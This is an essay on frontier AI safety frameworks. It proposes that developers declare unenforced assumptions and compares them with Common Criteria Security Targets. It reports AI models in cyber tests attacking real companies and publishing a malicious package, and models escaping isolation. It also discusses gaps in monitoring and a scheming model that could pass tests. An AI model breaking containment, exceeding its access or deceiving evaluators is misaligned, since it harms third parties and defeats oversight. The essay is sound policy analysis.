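# Declaring Unenforced Assumptions in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

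## Safety frameworks and the kinds of statement they contain

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The frameworks were originally voluntary, but some laws now refer to them. A developer may also publish a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

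Statements in safety frameworks differ considerably in what supports them. A statement about a safeguard may describe a mechanism that prevents an action, a rule that someone monitors, a plan, or a condition that the developer believes holds but has never checked. There is a case for labelling each statement by type, but there are also serious objections.

### Origins and usual parts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines this as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. Part of the appeal was that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could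 still agree to continue scaling unless tests found a dangerous capability, and in that case to wait until protections improved.

METR gave the example of a model that could help someone build a bioweapon. The developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If it could not keep users from getting the help, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security was good enough.

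METR said a good policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under accountability, it asked how outsiders can verify that the developer is keeping its commitments, "or notice if it isn't". It also suggested an escape clause for a developer that thinks its rivals' scaling poses unacceptable risks and has exhausted other ways of preventing those risks. The developer could continue scaling in some scenarios, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

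Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements at each higher level, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It also committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to comply with the safety procedures, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

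The practice spread through an international agreement. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed voluntary commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the companies. Under the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each was to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep a risk below the threshold.

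Most frameworks now have three main parts. Capability thresholds describe the model abilities that would make stronger protection necessary. Safeguards are the protections, chiefly security for the weights and limits on what users can get from the model. Governance covers who decides, who oversees the decision and how the policy changes. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine had capability thresholds, eleven had measures for weight security, and all twelve had some deployment safeguard and some provision for accountability. Only eight set conditions for halting development.

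Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, sorted criticisms of the frameworks into three groups: they were too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify from outside. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide. More detail would help with some of these problems, but it would not by itself help a reader who can't tell what makes an already specific statement true.

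### One sentence, four kinds

Safety during tests of a model's hacking ability can depend heavily on whether the statement "test environments have no internet access" is true. Developers run these tests by asking the model to break into a practice target on a closed network. They often leave out the safeguards that ship with the released product, because they want to find out what the underlying model can do. Without those safeguards, the closed network provides most of the protection for everyone else.

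A safety framework may describe an **enforced control**, a safeguard that a mechanism upholds by blocking a breach or stopping the work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes controls of this kind. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company trains its models without live internet access and behind network barriers. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A separate system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt instruction. It also cuts off output from the most capable research models if it becomes unavailable.

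The same sentence may describe a **monitored control**, which is a rule that a model or a person can break, backed by a system that looks for breaches and a response when it finds one. OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026 worked this way, alongside its network isolation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system paged staff. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, though a capable model that had gained internet access could do a lot in that time.

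An **aspirational measure** is a safeguard that the developer aims to have but does not have in place. A company that had sealed some of its test environments and was still working on the rest might write the sentence to describe its goal. Developers sometimes label such aims as aspirations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context.

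Finally, the sentence may be an **unenforced assumption**, a condition that a safety claim relies on but that the developer has no mechanism to uphold. Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that it had been relying on one. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests run in environments belonging to an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic's prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither company knew. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise reported Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

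In four runs, one model attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic wrote that running models without their usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." That sentence contains both a safety claim and the condition it depended on, but for months nobody had confirmed that the condition held.

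Enforced controls also fail. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI's isolation was enforced, but it depended on the assumption that the isolation software had no flaw the models could find. Every enforced control rests on some further assumption like this, so no developer can enforce everything its safety claims depend on, and a list of unenforced assumptions would never be empty.

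### A test for sorting them

Readers can usually tell which kind of statement a sentence is by asking what would happen if it were false, who would notice, and how soon, but they can't tell from the wording alone.

| Kind | If a test environment does have internet access | Who would notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced control | A barrier blocks the connection, or an automatic system stops the run | Staff, through an automatic alert or log | At once or nearly so |
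| Monitored control | The model can use the connection until someone responds | Staff on call, once the monitoring raises an alert | Minutes to hours |
| Aspirational measure | Nothing changes, since the gap was there all along | The developer already knows | Before it publishes the sentence |
| Unenforced assumption | The work carries on and the safety claim is wrong | Perhaps nobody, until an incident or a review | Weeks, months or never |

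Anthropic's incidents show why the last column matters. The earliest dated from April, but the company did not begin the review that found them until 23 July, prompted by another company's accident. Relying on such accidents is a poor way to learn that an assumption has failed. The review covered 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts put the number of cases at four, all in the same partner's tests.

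Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had watched some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Under the classification test, this monitoring was an assumption because it missed the breach for about three months, though on paper it might look like a monitored control. The environment's configuration was also a mechanism, but it belonged to the partner, and Anthropic conceded that it had largely been relying on that single layer.

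A sentence can also change from one kind of statement to another without a change in wording. After the incidents, Anthropic built an automated classifier for its internal cyber tests. When it flags an attempt to escape or an unexpected connection, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. That makes "no internet access" an enforced control inside the company, at least for the attempts the classifier recognises. Anthropic asked partners that run tests to commit to a set of practices, including no internet access by default and a configuration check before every evaluation. A partner's promise does not let Anthropic enforce the restriction itself, so for those tests the sentence remains partly an assumption unless Anthropic verifies it.

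Anthropic also advised partners to phrase limits in prompts to models as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The same distinction applies to policy documents. If someone misconfigures the machine, an instruction is still a valid rule, but a claim becomes false, and any person or model relying on it is reasoning from a false premise.

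### How firmly the developer promises

A developer can promise a safeguard as a commitment, a plan or a hope, in decreasing order of firmness. Readers can infer very little from the firmness of the promise about whether a mechanism, monitoring or nothing upholds the safeguard, but it is easy to mistake a firm promise for a strong safeguard.

OpenAI described its August monitoring as "required" for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models above a set capability use tools. The monitoring raises an alert, and people are then expected to call a pause. It is not a barrier, though wording as firm as "required" could suggest one.

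A developer can firmly commit to something that does not exist yet. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to writing the safety measures for its fourth level before its models reached the third, while acknowledging that those measures might require solving open research problems. The classifier that Anthropic built in 2026 already blocks actions outright, but the company made only a fairly weak commitment to its future by listing it among "preliminary measures".

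Summaries of the frameworks tend to sound firmer than the frameworks themselves. METR's list of common elements referred to "commitments" to halt development and deployment, but to "intentions" to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, set up oversight and update the policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described frameworks as setting out tests and mitigations that developers "intend to implement". These distinctions are useful, but they leave open what would happen if a safeguard failed.

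Unenforced assumptions are not on the scale of promises. Anthropic assumed that Irregular's machines were offline and relied on this, but had not promised it to the public. Someone who searches a framework for weak verbs such as "aim to" and "may" will find the aspirational measures but can still miss the assumptions, which tend to be written as plain statements of fact or not written down.

### The question in dispute

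Should a frontier safety framework mark each safeguard as enforced, monitored or aspirational, and list the unenforced assumptions its safety claims rely on? Stating assumptions has a precedent in Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Under that standard, a product's security document states the assumptions made about the product's surroundings.

The argument for declaring assumptions is that nobody can judge a safety claim without knowing its conditions, and outsiders can only ask about a condition if the developer has written it down. The argument against, based on the record of Common Criteria, is that a list of assumptions can be used to set aside the hard problems, so that a product passes its evaluation under conditions its users never meet. Developers argue for flexible wording because safeguards and the science behind them change too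 quickly for fixed labels. Anthropic called its first commitments a "current best guess", and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained why.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an assumption stays true for as long as the document relies on it, and whether anyone outside the company can check.

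## How a Common Criteria evaluation declares its assumptions

Most customers can't judge the security of an IT product themselves, and many don't want to rely on the developer's word. Under Common Criteria, a laboratory examines the product for them, and a certification body may then review the laboratory's findings and issue a certificate. The laboratory can't inspect every building and network where customers will install the product, so the developer has to state its assumptions about those sites.

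A group of governments that recognise one another's certificates publishes the standard, and ISO and IEC also publish it as ISO/IEC 15408. Common Criteria's *Publications* lists the governments' edition as CC:2022 and makes its latest errata mandatory. Part 1, Common Criteria (2022), sets out the general model. ISO and IEC issued a new edition of that part in May 2026, but ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists the main changes as revised terminology, changes to some technical rules on conformance, and corrections of mistakes. The clauses on threats, policies and assumptions remain in place.

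### The product and its boundary

The first step is to define what the evaluator will examine, which the standard calls the target of evaluation. This may be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. The developer draws a boundary around the target, and everything outside it, including the rest of the same product, belongs to the operational environment. Nobody may present an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole. Catalogues of certified products often list the product by name, so a customer must read further to learn how much of it the evaluator examined.

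The evaluation also covers only certain settings. An operating system can run with many combinations of options, some of which would make it fail its security requirements. The developer's guidance for the evaluated product therefore tends to allow far fewer configurations than the ordinary manual, and sometimes only one. Every configuration it allows has to meet the requirements. Together these are called the evaluated configuration, and if a customer turns on an option outside it, the evaluation no longer covers the system they are running.

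### The Security Target

The developer sets all this out in a document called the Security Target. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a guide from the security testing company atsec, lists the document's main parts in order: an introduction that identifies the product, any claims to conform to other documents, the security problem, the security objectives and the security requirements. atsec also advises developers to write the Security Target for users and to avoid relying on material that users may not be able to get.

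The security problem has three elements:

- A **threat** is a harmful action that someone or something could take against an asset, such as a hacker remotely copying confidential files from a company network.
- An **organisational security policy** is a rule that applies where the product will run. A government might require all its products to follow a national standard for generating passwords.
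- An **assumption** is a condition that the environment has to meet for the product to provide its security. It may concern physical surroundings (administrators' consoles are in a restricted area), people (users don't write down their passwords) or connections.

The standard's example of an assumption about connections is that the product has no link to an untrusted network. This closely resembles the statement about internet access that turned out to be false in Anthropic's tests.

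Developers can make assumptions only about the product's environment. They can't assume that their own login screen works, because the evaluation is supposed to check that. The evaluator treats the assumptions as true, and according to Common Criteria "they are not tested in any way". An evaluator who reviews the Security Target can still object that an assumption is unrealistic for that type of product. The standard doesn't govern how the developer arrives at the security problem definition, although it warns that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the quality of that definition.

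The security objectives describe the solution in ordinary language, and the developer divides them between the product and its environment. An objective for the product might be to identify all users before giving them access. An objective for the environment might be to train those users first. If a product depends on another company's component that the evaluator can't assess because the evidence isn't available, the developer has to place that component in the environment and add an objective that it works as intended. Irregular's network configuration would probably have belonged in the environment if Anthropic had written a Security Target for its tests.

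Next comes a rationale that links the objectives to the security problem. It has to follow a tracing rule:

1. Every objective traces to at least one threat, policy or assumption, so there are no objectives without a purpose.
2. Every threat, policy and assumption has at least one objective tracing to it, so nothing in the security problem goes unanswered.
3. Assumptions trace only to objectives for the environment, never to objectives for the product.

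The developer also has to justify the links by showing that the objectives, if achieved, would counter each threat, enforce each policy and uphold each assumption. Each listed assumption therefore has to lead to a goal that somebody outside the product can work towards. For "Administrators are trustworthy", the goal could be training administrators or restricting who can become one.

Finally, the developer translates the objectives for the product into security functional requirements. Their standardised language makes them precise enough to test and lets customers compare products. A separate set of assurance requirements specifies how the evaluator will examine the product. The objectives for the environment stay in ordinary language because no evaluator will test them.

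A Security Target can claim to conform to a Protection Profile, which is a template for a type of product, such as a firewall or an operating system. The profile contains the security problem and the requirements that products of that type should share. Under the strictest kind of conformance, "exact conformance", the developer also can't add requirements from outside the profile.

Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, each a ready-made package of assurance requirements. At higher levels, the evaluator examines the product's design, development and resistance to attack in more depth. A higher level doesn't mean the product has more security features, and it doesn't extend the evaluation to the environment. Evaluators take the assumptions as given at every level, including EAL7.

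### What the evaluator tests

The standard distinguishes between the sufficiency and the correctness of security controls. Controls are *sufficient* if they would counter the threats when working as the developer claims, and *correct* if they do work as claimed.

The evaluator judges sufficiency from the Security Target, checking that the document is coherent and that the objectives for the product and the environment would together solve the security problem. The evaluator judges correctness by examining the product, which can include testing it, studying its design, looking for vulnerabilities and inspecting the physical security of the site where the developer builds it. For the environment, the evaluator checks only that the controls would be sufficient if they worked, and does not check that they work.

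Common Criteria gives several reasons for not checking the controls at the customer's site. The standard is suited to assessing products and how developers make them, and the customer's site is outside its scope. Checking every control would take time and money, perhaps too much to be feasible. Some of the controls may also have been evaluated separately.

Customers can still check the environment by other means. If an operating system needs protection from an untrusted network, the customer can buy a firewall that has passed its own evaluation. If the objective is that administrators don't behave maliciously, the standard suggests that the customer could add penalties to the administrators' contracts. Penalties would presumably deter some people, but they are much weaker evidence than a laboratory test.

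The evaluator does usually check whether the product's guidance fully reflects the environment objectives. This establishes that the developer has told customers what they need to do, but not that customers do it.

### What the certificate asserts

The result of all this is a conditional statement. It is easiest to see with three letters:

- **R**: the product meets its security functional requirements.
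- **E**: the environment achieves its security objectives.
- **S**: the security problem is solved, with every threat countered, every policy enforced and every assumption upheld.

The evaluation supports the claim that **if R and E, then S**. The review of the Security Target supports the implication, and the examination of the product supports R, with a degree of confidence that depends on the assurance requirements. The customer has to supply the evidence for E, because the evaluation provides none.

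The assumptions enter through E. Under the tracing rule, achieving the environment objectives is enough to make the assumptions true. So if an assumption is false, at least one of those objectives has not been achieved, and E is false.

When E is false, the certificate gives no assurance that the product counters the threats, though the product may still be secure. A router in an unlocked cupboard might go years without anyone touching it, but its owner can't cite the certificate as a reason to expect that. The laboratory's findings about R are still true of the router it tested, but they no longer support the conclusion the customer cares about.

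Common Criteria therefore tells customers to check, before relying on an evaluation, that the security problem in the document matches their own, that their environment meets the objectives set for it, and that they have followed the guidance for installing and running the product. If any of these checks fails, "the associated assurance cannot be relied on". The standard has no reduced grade for customers who meet most of the objectives, so they must decide for themselves how useful the results still are.

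In safety framework terms, a Common Criteria assumption is unenforced from the developer's point of view, although the customer may well enforce it with a locked door or an automatic update system.

### A worked example: network devices

Routers, switches, firewalls and similar equipment have a shared template, the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025), written by the Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC), whose members come from certification bodies, laboratories and vendors. Version 4.0, released on 25 November 2025, contains seven assumptions that apply to every device, one more for devices made of several separate components, and four more for virtual devices, which run as software inside a virtual machine.

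Labels for threats begin with "T.", those for assumptions with "A." and those for objectives for the operational environment with "OE.". Software updates illustrate the division of labour, because the device does part of the job and the customer does part.

| Label | Content | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE (threat) | An attacker supplies a tampered update | Checks that the requirements address it |
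| FPT_TUD_EXT.1 (requirement) | The device protects the update process, so that it can reject a forgery | Tests the device |
| A.REGULAR_UPDATES (assumption) | An administrator regularly installs updates that respond to known vulnerabilities | Takes it as true |
| OE.UPDATES (environment objective) | The same condition, as a goal for the customer | Checks that the guidance reflects it |

A device that rejects every forged update will still become vulnerable if nobody installs the genuine ones. For A.REGULAR_UPDATES to hold, the customer needs someone to watch for the vendor's releases and install them. The profile specifies only that updates happen "on a regular basis", so it is hard to say whether a customer who updates once a year has met the objective.

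A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR traces to OE.TRUSTED_ADMIN, which requires the customer to have administrators who are properly trained, follow the guidance, choose strong passwords and have no malicious intent. If the device uses digital certificates to confirm the identity of other machines, administrators must also verify an issuing authority's certificate before telling the device to trust it, and remove certificates that later become untrustworthy. The profile explicitly does not require the device to withstand an administrator who actively tries to compromise it. Evaluations typically assume that administrators follow the Security Target's policies at all times, according to a note on the word "administrator" in the standard's definitions, reproduced in Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2025).

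Assumptions can also remove requirements from the product. A.PHYSICAL_PROTECTION is the assumption that the device is kept where attackers can't physically interfere with it, so the profile doesn't require it to resist tampering. OE.PHYSICAL correspondingly requires the customer to provide physical security that suits the value of the device and its data.

One assumption on the list, A.NO_THRU_TRAFFIC_PROTECTION, is closer to a limit on scope than a condition. It says that the device offers no assurance about protecting traffic that passes through it to other destinations. Most of a router's traffic is of this kind, and someone who knew only that the router was certified might not guess that it was excluded. The profile covers data that starts or ends at the device, such as administrators' commands and audit logs, and leaves the rest to other profiles or to the customer's other security measures.

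The profile requires exact conformance. Vendors can choose among some of the functional requirements, but they must accept the profile's list of assumptions, except for those that apply only to a different kind of device. A vendor therefore can't get a weak product through evaluation by adding a convenient assumption. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework has no outside template that fixes its list of assumptions.

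The profile also uses a shorter format, Direct Rationale, which maps threats directly to functional requirements and lists objectives only for the environment. This saves a step but leaves no written link from an assumption to the threats that would return if it failed. A customer who learns that nobody has updated a router for a year can see that OE.UPDATES has failed, but has to work out the consequences without help from the profile.

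Virtual devices show how much depends on the boundary. A virtual device relies on virtualisation software, which lets several virtual machines share one computer and keeps them apart. The profile gives vendors two options:

- **The virtualisation software is outside the boundary.** It belongs to the environment, and the vendor has to specify which versions are compatible. Under A.VS_ISOLATION, the profile takes it as given that this software isolates the virtual machines and adequately protects itself from anything running inside them.
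- **The virtualisation software is inside the boundary.** It now has to meet the relevant requirements itself. The laboratory tests the device on every virtualisation system and hardware platform that the vendor names, unless the vendor can show that some are equivalent. In return for the stronger evidence, customers can't run unrelated virtual machines on the same computer.

A vendor can move the boundary of the evaluation so that the evaluator tests something that was previously assumed, but this means more testing and a more restricted product. OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 through a flaw in the software that isolated them. A Common Criteria-style document would have either listed that isolation as an assumption or put it inside the boundary and called for tests of it, although tests might not have found a flaw that nobody knew about.

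### The same device in other fields

Auditors of cloud and IT companies write similar conditions into SOC 2 reports, which assess a service company's controls against criteria from the American accountancy profession. The IT company ANS (2025) asserted that its controls had achieved its commitments over the year if its customers and subcontractors had also operated the controls that ANS assumed in its design. In the report on the travel company ATPI (2025), the auditor describes such customer controls as "necessary, along with controls at ATPI". In OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, the auditor made its opinion conditional on a cloud subcontractor's controls and noted that it had not evaluated them. The auditor's opinion in the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) of METR, an AI evaluator, also depends on a subcontractor having applied the controls that METR assumed in its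 design. Suppliers of safety-related car components also publish "assumptions of use", which the carmaker has to check when it builds the component into a vehicle.

Even a mathematical proof needs such a list. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that its code behaves as specified. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions, including that the hardware works correctly, that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the system in a proper initial state. The developers argue that a complete list is a strength, because anyone who wants to trust the system can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. They also admit that one assumption is false. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model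 includes every relevant channel for information, but the model leaves out timing, so the result holds only for the channels in the model. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output instead.

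## What lab frameworks say about their safeguards now

Common Criteria requires vendors to state their assumptions under a separate heading. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's two frameworks have no such heading. They mix all four kinds of statement, sometimes in a single table cell, so readers have to sort the statements themselves to find out what upholds a safeguard.

The documents in force in December 2026 differ in age. Anthropic last amended its policy in July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and its Frontier Governance Framework from May 2026.

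### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and had amended it four times by 8 July. The core of the policy is a three-column table of capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plan, and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever its competitors do. It hopes to promote the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

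The table has four rows, which come to roughly this:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What Anthropic expects |
|---|---|---|
| Models significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including classifiers, access controls, bug bounties and security for the weights | To meet the recommendation continuously, without a guarantee |
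| Models can replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection | The plan gives no forecast |
| Models have enough access and autonomy to carry out catastrophic sabotage | Describe capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk in its Risk Reports | To meet the recommendation continually, without a guarantee |
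| Models can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess alignment, improve its red-teaming, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | To lead the industry, without a guarantee about safety |

In each recommendation, Anthropic says a developer "should make a strong argument" that a certain harm won't become significantly more likely, and lists measures that the argument will probably require. This sets a target but leaves the choice of safeguards open. For novel weapons, for example, meeting the target probably requires security around level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, but Anthropic's own plan for that category doesn't mention the level.

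The "we expect" sentences are forecasts about whether Anthropic will hit the target. They name no safeguard, so they don't fit any of the four kinds. Anthropic's explanations of why it can't guarantee the forecasts are more informative, because they imply what each forecast depends on. Anthropic says it can't guarantee the first forecast, on weapons, because attackers keep adapting, so that forecast holds only while attackers lack a reliable way around the protections. It says it can't guarantee the third row's forecast, on sabotage, because models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", so that forecast holds only while Anthropic's tests still reveal how its models behave.

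These come close to declared assumptions, but Anthropic offers them as reasons for not making a promise and doesn't name a person or system responsible for checking either one. For weapons, the same table cell partly fills this gap by listing bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and threat intelligence, both of which can reveal new ways around the protections. For sabotage, Anthropic's plan consists only of reporting, and it mentions the monitoring only as something to describe in a Risk Report.

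The split between plans and recommendations shows how firmly Anthropic commits to a safeguard, but not what makes the safeguard work. The middle column lists three quite different things under "we will". Classifiers, separate programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs, can block a dangerous answer. Threat intelligence can only find misuse so that someone can respond. Anthropic plans to "achieve" comprehensive logging of AI development, so the logging wasn't complete when the company wrote the sentence.

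The right column is just as mixed. One of its measures against sabotage is "Monitoring and/or restricting AI behavior and usage internally". Anthropic already does some of this, so a recommendation may describe a safeguard that exists while a plan describes one that doesn't. The "and/or" also means that monitoring alone would satisfy the measure, although only a restriction stops the action itself.

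Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which the company clearly labels "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it. The label is useful for aspirational measures, but Anthropic also says the Roadmap describes the plans in the table's middle column more fully. Some of the table's "we will" statements may therefore be Roadmap goals, and someone reading only the table can't tell which.

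The most explicit assumption is in the change log at the back of Anthropic's framework. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard does not have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a government. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and its protections remain the minimum in the current plan for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reasoned that misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model.

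This works much like the network device profile's assumption that administrators are trustworthy. It states whom the security isn't designed to stop and why the developer thinks that is acceptable. Anthropic doesn't expect this to remain acceptable. It recommends that developers across the industry protect models that automate research even against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

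The same row of recommendations contains another assumption. Anthropic would not require developers to defend their weights against organisations that belong to a credible industry-wide safety regime. A developer following this advice would rely on other companies, or perhaps governments, to follow rules it cannot enforce.

Some of Anthropic's firmest promises also depend on facts about competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong safety argument if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must therefore make a judgment about other companies' secret projects, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions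 hold.

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a more detailed document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. The report has to cover how Anthropic chooses which threats to assess, what those threats are, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place and how effective they are, and any other considerations material to the analysis. Assumptions could go under that last item, but the policy doesn't name them. The policy also calls for Anthropic to track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it describes, to keep the account accurate over time.

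### Monitoring and blocking in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has already drawn a distinction close to the one between enforced and monitored controls. In a spring 2026 risk report, it put "asynchronous monitoring" and "blocking interventions" under separate headings. Asynchronous monitoring runs separately from the model activity it reviews, so it can miss the chance to prevent a harmful action. A blocking intervention is supposed to stop the action.

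The monitoring heading covers automated offline monitoring, offline monitoring during training and evaluations, other checks of the same type, and the response to incidents. It also includes a section on how effective the monitoring is. The blocking heading covers four categories:

- security for model weights
- sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) during training and evaluations
- AI-assisted reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to code
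- sandboxing and blocking classifiers when Anthropic uses models internally

The two headings correspond fairly well to monitored and enforced controls. They also show that a developer can make this distinction publicly, at least by category, without telling attackers how to get around the controls.

Reviews of code changes are harder to classify. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed "pull-request monitoring" alongside its other monitoring, but by spring Anthropic had put AI-assisted reviews under the blocking heading. Perhaps the reviews had become able to stop a change, or perhaps Anthropic had reconsidered how to describe them. This matters because a review that must finish before code goes live can keep a dangerous change out, while one that runs afterwards can only find it. The label would be more useful if Anthropic also stated whether the reviews must finish before code goes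 live.

The February appendix also listed "active AI safety R&D" among its safeguards. Research may eventually produce a safeguard, but ongoing research doesn't itself block or detect anything. A list organised by the four kinds would probably have to put the research's intended results under aspirational measures.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period up to 15 July, acknowledged that offline monitoring did not yet reach all employees or all use of the company's sensitive computing clusters. Blocking has had gaps in coverage too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. "Blocking" accurately described what the classifiers did where they ran, but the description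 relied on the unstated assumption that they ran on all the traffic that mattered.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses one standard for nearly everything, which is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Safeguards for a model that reaches the High capability threshold must meet this standard before deployment, and those for a model that reaches the higher Critical threshold must also meet it during development.

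*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, objects that sufficiently minimising the risk would be both necessary and sufficient at any level of danger, so the standard doesn't indicate how much assurance OpenAI needs. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but OpenAI's procedure is more specific. For each safeguard, staff must choose how to measure its effectiveness and what score it must reach. They describe its effectiveness in a Safeguards Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. This process may produce a precise standard, but readers of the framework can't see it in advance.

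OpenAI comes nearest to sorting its safeguards in a list of eight "potential claims" that it might make about a deployment. It groups them by the source of danger: three concern malicious users and five concern a misaligned model. Sorted by what would make them true, the claims look different:

- **A mechanism would block the harm.** The model might lack the output channels or permissions that it would need to cause harm. OpenAI calls this "System Architecture".
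- **Someone or something would catch the harm.** Usage monitoring might stop malicious users before they did too much damage. Human and AI oversight might detect a model's harmful actions, and it would count as an enforced control if it also prevented them.
- **The harm would not arise.** Trusted users might never misuse the model, or the model might have good values, follow instructions reliably or lack the ability to act alone.

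The remaining claim, that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, falls somewhere between the first and last groups, because training does make the model refuse, but the refusal is part of the model's behaviour rather than a barrier outside it.

OpenAI may have strong evidence for a claim in the last group, and it can test some of these claims. But if a test gives the wrong answer, nothing in the claim itself stops the harm. According to the same critique, OpenAI's appendix allows one or more of the misalignment claims to be sufficient for each route to harm. In principle, OpenAI could rely only on the claim that the model has good values for a given route. The critique also disputes the evidence OpenAI might use for that claim, on the grounds that a scheming model could behave well in tests and take a catastrophic action only rarely.

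OpenAI's framework has an appendix of example safeguards, which the company warns "should not be construed as a definitive checklist". The examples show what safeguards OpenAI is thinking about, but they don't establish that any particular one is in place.

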